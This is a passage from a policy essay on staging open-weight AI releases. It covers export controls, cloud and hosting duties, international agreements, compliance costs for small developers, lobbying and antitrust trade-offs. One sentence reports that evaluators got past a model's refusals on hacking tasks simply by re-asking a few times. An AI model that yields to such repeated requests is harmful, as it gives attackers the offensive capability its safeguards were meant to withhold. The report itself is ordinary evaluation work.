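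The Chinese draft distinguishes hosted access from the transfer of weights, as a staging law would. American law does not yet make this distinction. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) summarises an explanation by an account linked to the state broadcaster, which said that foreigners could go on using Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps without any new restriction. The controls would apply when a company transfers the model itself or deploys it on servers abroad.

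So far, the new procedure looks more like a duty to notify the government than a barrier. Companies have to register before exporting a listed technology, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had both done so within a week of the draft. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its registration covered several models it had recently released and others it expected to release, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). That registration can't have been a condition of releasing the models already published, and since it also covers several future models at once, it probably didn't involve close study of each.

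The hacking provisions could matter more. The draft would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). GLM-5.3 is very good at discovering vulnerabilities, but anyone could already download it. The provisions might keep the next GLM in China if officials applied them to general models with this ability, but they would change little if officials applied them only to specialised hacking tools.

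Large open releases have continued since the draft. In November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) calls it the largest open model in the world. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 showed that a Chinese company may withhold weights for safety reasons without being ordered to, but the delay lasted only two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Landolt and colleagues estimated that defenders would need several times that long for Mythos.

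These signs aren't enough to assume that China will stop publishing. Its draft seems to protect Chinese data and technology more than it protects foreigners from misuse, and officials could loosen it whenever they thought wide use of Chinese models abroad was more valuable. But if they did block a release, L would grow whatever their reason.

### Publishing from abroad, moving and mirrors

An American developer could also try to escape a national rule, most simply by sending the weights to a foreign subsidiary and publishing them from there. A statute can deal with this by applying to the developer and its affiliates wherever they upload the file. Congress would have to write this clearly, because a rule that covered only releases "in the United States" would lead to arguments about where a download happens.

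It is harder to stop a whole company from moving abroad, but China has intervened after such a move. Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, moved abroad and then agreed to a $2 billion sale to Meta. In April 2026 China's state planner ordered Meta to undo the purchase. Officials also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had left China had broken export-control law, The Straits Times reported. A government can use such powers while a company's people, investors or technology still have ties to the country, but it can do far less about a company that started abroad.

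Frontier developers also depend on data centres, and Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts about 75% of the world's computing capacity. A company training the largest models would therefore struggle to leave altogether. A small company that fine-tunes existing open models, or a few researchers, could leave easily.

Mirrors, which are copies of a file on other sites, mainly weaken restrictions imposed after a model's weights are published, as takedowns after leaks have shown. American officials could order Hugging Face, which is based in New York, to remove a model, but not AtomGit, a Chinese platform. Xinhua reports that Chinese platforms of this kind have more than 11 million registered users.

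### Market access for every model

MacCarthy proposes that all models, open or closed, foreign or domestic, be required to comply with American safety rules to enter the American market. A model that failed its assessment could not lawfully be offered in the United States. This would stop American developers from complaining that the law restricts only them, and it would reach the businesses that use most AI.

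The usual objection is that a ban would only affect people who obey it. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that weights spread around the world in minutes, so criminals abroad would download them while American companies and researchers lost access. MacCarthy replies that governments outlaw many things that determined people can still get, and that driving a model underground makes it much less attractive to everyone else. He compares this with gun control. The comparison works for casual misuse, where a little inconvenience can deter people, but less well for a skilled hacking group, which needs only one copy and can use it against American targets from anywhere.

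MacCarthy concedes that American law can't easily reach data centres, developers and customers abroad. A market condition therefore doesn't change L. In the example with a 12-month delay and a five-month lag, foreigners would still get the foreign model after five months, while law-abiding Americans would have no equivalent weights for the whole year. That may be worthwhile for a model that tests have shown to be dangerous, but it would be a bad way to enforce a waiting period for every model.

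Once a foreign model's weights are public, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can test them without the developer's cooperation. But the model has already been released by then, so the test can only inform a decision about American users, hosts and cloud services. To test the weights earlier, officials would need the developer to submit them, and a developer that gives its weights away may not earn enough in the United States to agree.

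### Export controls, hosting sites and cloud providers

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint has to be somewhere the government has power and the user has few alternatives, so checking for one is a useful way to judge any such measure.

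The United States can most clearly control the release of an American model before publication, while the developer still has the only copy and an order to that one company can hold it back. It has no such opportunity with a model that a Chinese company trained in China.

A country that sells advanced chips can also limit how many a foreign developer gets. This could lengthen L, but it works slowly and developers adapt. Moonshot said it had raised its computing efficiency by 250% while building Kimi K3 with limited hardware, according to Xinhua.

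Governments could also restrict hosted access to stop foreign developers from training models on an American model's answers. This might slow rivals during the hosted stage, but the June controls on Anthropic showed how hard it is to restrict access by nationality.

Duties on hosting sites and cloud providers would apply to foreign models too. A law could require hosting sites to remove a listed model and forbid cloud providers from running it. MacCarthy argues that this would reach most users, because they download weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

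A cloud rule works better on larger models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at four bits each its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, and most people would have to rent the hardware to run it. GLM-5.3 has only 320 billion parameters, which take up about 160 gigabytes. Muse Spark Open is two and a half times as large as GLM-5.3 and runs on two desktop computers, so a determined hacker could run GLM-5.3 at home. The rule would therefore restrict Kimi K3 much more than GLM-5.3, which Epoch rates as the best open model for hacking.

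Cloud providers would also have trouble recognising a listed model. A customer can rename it, fine-tune it or merge it with another, and the provider would have to inspect private workloads to find out. A narrower duty would require providers to remove listed models from their own catalogues of ready-made models and to act on specific reports. That would keep listed models out of ordinary commercial products without requiring providers to search every customer's files.

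### International agreement

If every country with a capable developer delayed equally dangerous models for the same period, foreign releases would not undermine any one country's delay. MacCarthy therefore sees cooperation, above all with China, as the real solution. He thinks it is feasible if the goals stay narrow and technical. He notes that the two countries already work together against child abuse networks and online scams. The two countries planned to begin talks on AI safety in September.

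MacCarthy and Hedlin disagree about how the United States could gain influence in such talks. MacCarthy wants to offer access to the American market in return for compliance. Hedlin thinks the United States should first build strong open-weight models, because China might otherwise see a proposed limit as an attempt to cripple its industry. If both countries had frontier open models, each would give up something similar under a limit. Hedlin suggests that the government promise to pay tens of billions of dollars for American open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. He also wants the United States to share methods for making open weights safer, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

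Unlike violations of many arms-control treaties, a violation of a staging agreement would be immediately visible to both governments, because publishing weights is a public act. As with a national law, though, the penalty would have to deter developers before they publish. The tests that come before publication would be harder to check, and each side might suspect the other of approving its own companies too easily. Other countries would also have to join eventually, such as France, where Mistral is based.

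Governments could first negotiate a smaller agreement than a common delay. Each would warn the other some weeks before a company in its country publishes a model with serious hacking ability, and let the other's testers examine the model through a hosted service. This would give foreign defenders some time to prepare even if neither government agreed to stop a release.

### A pointless duty or a few useful months

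On one reading of the evidence, foreign releases make an American duty pointless. The best open models are mostly Chinese, so the duty would mainly delay American models that add little to what people can already download. Those foreign models are also useful to attackers. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users, and turn them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. When AISI ran V4-Pro on its simulated networks, an attempt cost about $1.19 at DeepSeek's prices, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI could get past its safeguards by asking again a few times.

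The other reading is that a lag of a few months behind the frontier is still useful. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar ability without the safeguards. The Firefox result supports this, because those attacks only work on users who haven't received the fix, and extra weeks let more of them get it. Landolt and colleagues' two estimates of the best window are 12 and 24 weeks, or about 3 and 5.5 months. A lag of four to seven months would cover the shorter window completely and the longer one in many cases.

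The evidence fits the second reading for a model that is clearly ahead of every open one, and the first reading for a model that isn't. It therefore supports delaying a model that is clearly ahead by about three or four months and not delaying other models, rather than delaying both by a year. Even a short delay is easier to justify for hacking than for biological risks, because defenders can fix much less in a few months for biological risks.

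## Who gains and who loses from a staging duty

A delay of three or four months would cost some companies much more than others. Critics of rules on open-weight models often claim that the rules burden small developers most, that they protect companies selling hosted access, and that large companies will shape them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a staging duty could be expensive for small developers even if no large company had asked for it, and it could protect hosted services even if compliance were free.

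### What compliance costs a small developer

The cost of a safety report, an outside audit and a set of worst-case tests doesn't fall in proportion to the developer's size. The table uses an illustrative cost of $5 million for companies that only just reach the two higher tiers in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill.

| Company at the bottom of the tier | Three-year revenue | Three-year AI spending | $5 million as a share of revenue | As a share of AI spending |
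|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Large" developer | $50 million | $1 billion | 10% | 0.5% |
| "Very large" developer | $5 billion | $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.05% |

The burden is a hundred times heavier for the smaller company as a share of revenue, but only ten times heavier as a share of AI spending. Spending is the better guide here, because a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can probably spend another half a percent, even if it has hardly any sales.

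Most small developers would fall outside the bill because they train models with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. But the definition of a frontier model could cover some of them by accident, because it counts the computing power of the original training run as well as that of any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, a start-up that fine-tunes another developer's very large open model has trained a frontier model itself. It would then have to publish a report, and under a staging duty with the same definition, it would have to host its version before sharing it. Congress could avoid this by counting only the computing power that the company itself used.

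Waiting may cost a start-up more than the paperwork does. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and relies on free downloads to attract paying customers would spend $20 million during a 60-day hosted period. It could earn some of that back by selling access, but only if it has customers and servers.

### Evidence from banks, cement and websites

Research on other industries supports the worry about fixed costs. Drew Dahl, Andrew Meyer and Michelle Clark Neely of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reported in 2016 that compliance accounted for about 9% of non-interest expenses at the smallest American community banks they surveyed, and about 3% at the largest. The economist Stephen Ryan found that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act made it much more expensive to enter the American cement industry. This harmed cement buyers but helped existing producers, who faced fewer new rivals.

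The banking result applies only partly to AI. There are thousands of small banks, but few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and training costs those companies far more than compliance. Ryan's result is more relevant to companies deciding whether to enter the market, though the price of computing power already keeps most of them out.

Customers can also concentrate a market by avoiding small suppliers. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018. In the first week, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. The overall effect faded by the end of the year but lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

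Something similar could happen with AI models. If large developers' models came with an official safety assessment, a bank or cloud company might refuse any model without one. Small developers exempt from the assessment would then save money but lose customers, so they should be able to opt into it.

### A hosted period for a company that lives on downloads

Some developers give their weights away and hope to earn money later, for example from support or customised versions. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used Hugging Face data to estimate what developers gain from openness. The short-term benefits covered less than half of the immediate costs, so longer-term gains must explain much of the openness. This suggests that a short delay would not remove the main reason for publishing.

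However, models go out of date quickly. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models, typically kept its place for only a few months. If a model attracts new users for six months, a 60-day hosted period uses up a third of that time.

The hosted period also changes who can sell the model. Once weights are public, any company with suitable servers can offer access, and competition pushes the price down. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 such hosting companies in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, and some models had more than 20 hosts. Under a staging duty, only the developer and its contractors could sell access to a covered model for the first two months. This would benefit developers with plenty of servers, at the expense of specialist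 hosts such as Together AI and Groq.

A staging duty could be hard on a developer without enough servers to meet demand. Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers after launching Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its serving capacity, as Taboga (2026) reports in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Moonshot published the weights after 11 days, which allowed other companies to serve the model. If the law had required it to wait 60 days, those companies could have served the model during that period only as Moonshot's contractors. A staging law should not treat a temporary pause in sign-ups due to limited capacity as a failure to provide public access.

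### What open models do to prices

Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, according to Demirer and colleagues, yet they accounted for less than 30% of the tokens that OpenRouter processed in 2025. MIT Sloan summarises similar findings by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, who put the price difference at 87% and the open share at 20%. Both studies use OpenRouter data, so they don't independently confirm each other. That data excludes models that people run on their own machines, so both studies understate the use of open models.

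These figures give a rough upper limit on what sellers of closed models could gain. If open models process 25% of tokens at a tenth of the closed price, they account for about 3% of spending. If every open model disappeared and all their users switched to closed models without using less, closed-model revenue would rise by a third, but the users who switched would pay ten times as much.

A staging duty would have a far smaller effect, since it would delay only new frontier models. Customers could keep using every older open model, and most don't need the best model. Demirer and colleagues ranked use by model intelligence and found that even the 90th percentile was well below the top of the range.

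Hosted companies would still gain something. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes a model in which cheap open entrants take the least demanding customers, and a closed company cuts its mid-range prices to keep the next group. Delaying those entrants would let the company postpone that cut. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence that open models' market share moves with their relative price and ability, which suggests they compete with closed ones. But *State of AI* (2026), another OpenRouter study, finds that even drastic price differences don't fully shift demand, and that closed companies keep pricing power in the most important work.

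The largest companies offering hosted models may not be the main beneficiaries, judging by market movements around the launch of Kimi K3. Shares in Z.AI, which trades as Zhipu AI, fell by 35% and shares in MiniMax by 17%, while futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic fell by only 5% and 2%. Taboga's explanation is that large American companies have other advantages, such as distribution, customer relationships and computing capacity, while the Chinese laboratories mostly have their models. If so, delaying an open model would help its closest rivals most, including other open-weight developers. However, Taboga does not treat these falls as effects of the launch, because the futures trade on cryptocurrency exchanges and the launch coincided with company earnings and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

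### The campaign for open models

The third claim is about regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they regulate instead of the public. In July 2026, David Sacks warned that scrutiny of open models could lead to regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The article reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and noted that sellers of closed models would benefit from tighter scrutiny of open ones.

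Companies that profit from open models also organised. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter on the benefits of openness, appeared on 24 July with 25 initial signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to fund computing power and evaluation tools.

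These companies had commercial reasons to sign. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it benefits when many companies can run them. Tom's Hardware (2026) noted that all the model developers among the first signatories already published weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined within days, although most of their models are closed. A company's main business therefore doesn't always predict its position.

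Nearly 200 start-ups, organised as the Little Tech Association, wrote to President Trump and other officials to oppose a possible ban on Chinese open models. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* quotes one founder's prediction that a ban would make "hundreds of companies" die instantly. That prediction is untested, and it concerns losing cheap models altogether. A start-up that opposes a ban might still accept two months of hosted access, depending on what the developer charged.

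### Anthropic's position

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a late July statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that barring American businesses from using them would protect AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good".

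Amodei instead wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. The tests would cover all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but not less capable models built by start-ups and universities. He disputes, especially for biology, the letter's suggestion that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

This proposal would still favour Anthropic's business to some extent, because closed models can use filters to pass and open models can't rely on them. But that disadvantage comes from how open weights work and would exist whoever wrote the rule. A better sign of capture would be a rule that held back open models even after they had passed a fair worst-case test. A long fixed delay for all open weights would do that, but Amodei's proposal doesn't require it.

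Anthropic has also supported rules that it would have to follow. Axios reported that it endorsed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests every six months, while OpenAI backed a version without that requirement. This counts against the view that Anthropic only wants to restrict others, although an established company can afford such tests more easily than a new one.

### Who spent what in Washington

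The disclosed lobbying spending does not show closed-model companies far outspending everyone else. The table combines the letter's signatories with second-quarter figures from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 | Signed the open-weights letter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | Yes |
| Google | $3.57 million | Yes, within days |
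| Microsoft | $2.69 million | Yes |
| Anthropic | Nearly $2 million | No |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Yes, within days |

The four signatories together spent almost seven times as much on lobbying as Anthropic. But companies report only their total spending, without breaking it down by issue. Meta's lobbyists also worked on child safety, privacy and energy, and Anthropic also had to deal with export controls on its own models.

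OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying between July and September, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent another $5.9 million.

Election donations were much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the midterms. The donors included Anthropic, OpenAI, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm signed the letter. Because the donors disagreed about regulation, the total shows how much access the industry could buy but not which rule the money secured.

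The clearest case of possible influence in 2026 favoured open weights. MacCarthy thinks the campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association partly explains why the August framework exempts open models. The timing fits, since the letter appeared about a week before the framework was due, but officials also had other reasons for the exemption. If MacCarthy is right, companies that profit from open models won an exemption at the stage where public oversight matters most. Legislators should therefore be as suspicious of a blanket exemption for open weights as of a blanket delay.

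### Favouritism in early access

Under staged release, companies may also lobby to be among the first users. A bank with early access to a strong hacking model can fix its software before its competitors fix theirs. If its contract allows other uses, it can also use the model to build products and cut costs. The advantage of early access grows with the length of the restricted stage. Partners in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview had 13 days, while Anthropic's first Glasswing partners had nine weeks.

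The developer has reasons to choose its investors, best customers and companies whose praise would help sales as partners. Officials may prefer government contractors or political allies. These incentives don't prove that anyone chose partners unfairly in 2026, since many of Anthropic's partners maintain software that millions of people use. But a rejected company had no published standard to check the decision against.

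*AI Neutrality* (2026), a policy blueprint from Vanderbilt University, proposes barring model providers from unreasonably discriminating in price, speed or quality between similarly situated users. The rule would also cover the provider's own products. It would work well during a public hosted stage, when a developer might otherwise give its own app a faster version of the model than competitors get.

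Neutrality is harder to apply to a small defensive preview, because the preview is meant to exclude most people. A law could require the developer to publish its eligibility criteria, such as maintaining widely used software, and to give reasons for refusals. It could also reserve some places for hospitals and small utilities, and limit partners to defensive uses until public access begins. A neutral board could choose among eligible applicants, but it would need to decide within days because the preview would be short.

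### Size thresholds and public testing

Exempting small companies is the simplest way to reduce their costs, but revenue is an especially poor measure of size for open-weight developers. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion on AI in three years and given its models away might have earned only $40 million. It would fall below the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier, so it would not need a safety framework or the annual outside audit. An earlier draft would have exempted even more companies, because it covered only those with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, ArcaMax reported. The July text lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they could not correct a rule that covered too few companies.

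A size threshold would be better used to give small developers free testing. If 20 of them a year each needed $5 million of tests, the total would be $100 million, which a 0.1% levy on large companies with combined revenue of $100 billion would cover. This would remove most of the fixed cost for small developers without exempting dangerous models from testing. The signatories of Nvidia's letter might support part of this, since they asked for public spending on evaluation frameworks.

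Paying for a small developer's tests would not cover the cost of hosting its model during the compulsory period. Vanderbilt Law School recommends expanding public computing programmes for researchers and start-ups, such as the federal National AI Research Resource pilot and California's CalCompute. These programmes could also host the model, although they would need better security and enough capacity for real users.

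Testing could become expensive if only a few companies were qualified to do it. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, which may leave few candidates. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the government's auditors would report every year on the market for verifiers and on their independence. That report should also cover prices and waiting times, because a long wait for testing can hurt a small developer as much as the fee.

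### Published criteria and appeals

Published criteria help small companies more than large ones, which can ask their lobbyists what officials want. Published criteria also make favouritism easier to see, because a company can compare its results with those of a competitor that advanced to the next stage. The agency could discourage private pressure by publishing a list of the meetings it holds with developers and their rivals during each review.

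Appeal rights benefit developers less evenly. Under the July text, a developer can contest an emergency order at a hearing and then in the federal court in Washington. Meta could afford that and keep selling its other products in the meantime. A start-up with one model might run out of money before it won. A short written appeal to a technical panel, with no fee and a decision in two weeks, would help such a company more than another right to sue.

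People who think a release is dangerous should also be able to appeal, but competitors could use appeals to delay each other. The agency could accept evidence from anyone, including a rival, without letting an objection automatically pause the release timetable.

### An antitrust safe harbour in return for open weights

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a trade that could make staged release promote competition. Leading laboratories want Congress to shield them from antitrust liability when they cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation.

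An antitrust safe harbour could be valuable to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic because it could let them test each other's models earlier. Lawfare suggests that antitrust worries may explain why the two companies limited their 2025 joint safety evaluation to models they had already released. The public would get American open models that many hosts could sell at competitive prices. This would offset some of the advantage that a compulsory hosted period gives to closed companies.

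A company that doesn't need to cooperate can decline the trade, and one that accepts might publish a model too weak to compete with its paid ones unless the law defines "capable". The safe harbour also needs to be narrow. Companies allowed to discuss delaying a dangerous model could use the same meetings to discuss prices or to delay models that threaten their sales, so an antitrust official should attend and keep a record.

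The trade would also reverse the usual incentive in testing. A developer that wants to publish has a reason to hide dangerous abilities, but a closed company that has promised to publish may be happy for its model to fail, because it can then keep its weights private without losing the antitrust safe harbour. An independent evaluator would help if the company couldn't choose it. If a model failed, the law could also require the company to offer a safer one within a few months or lose the safe harbour.
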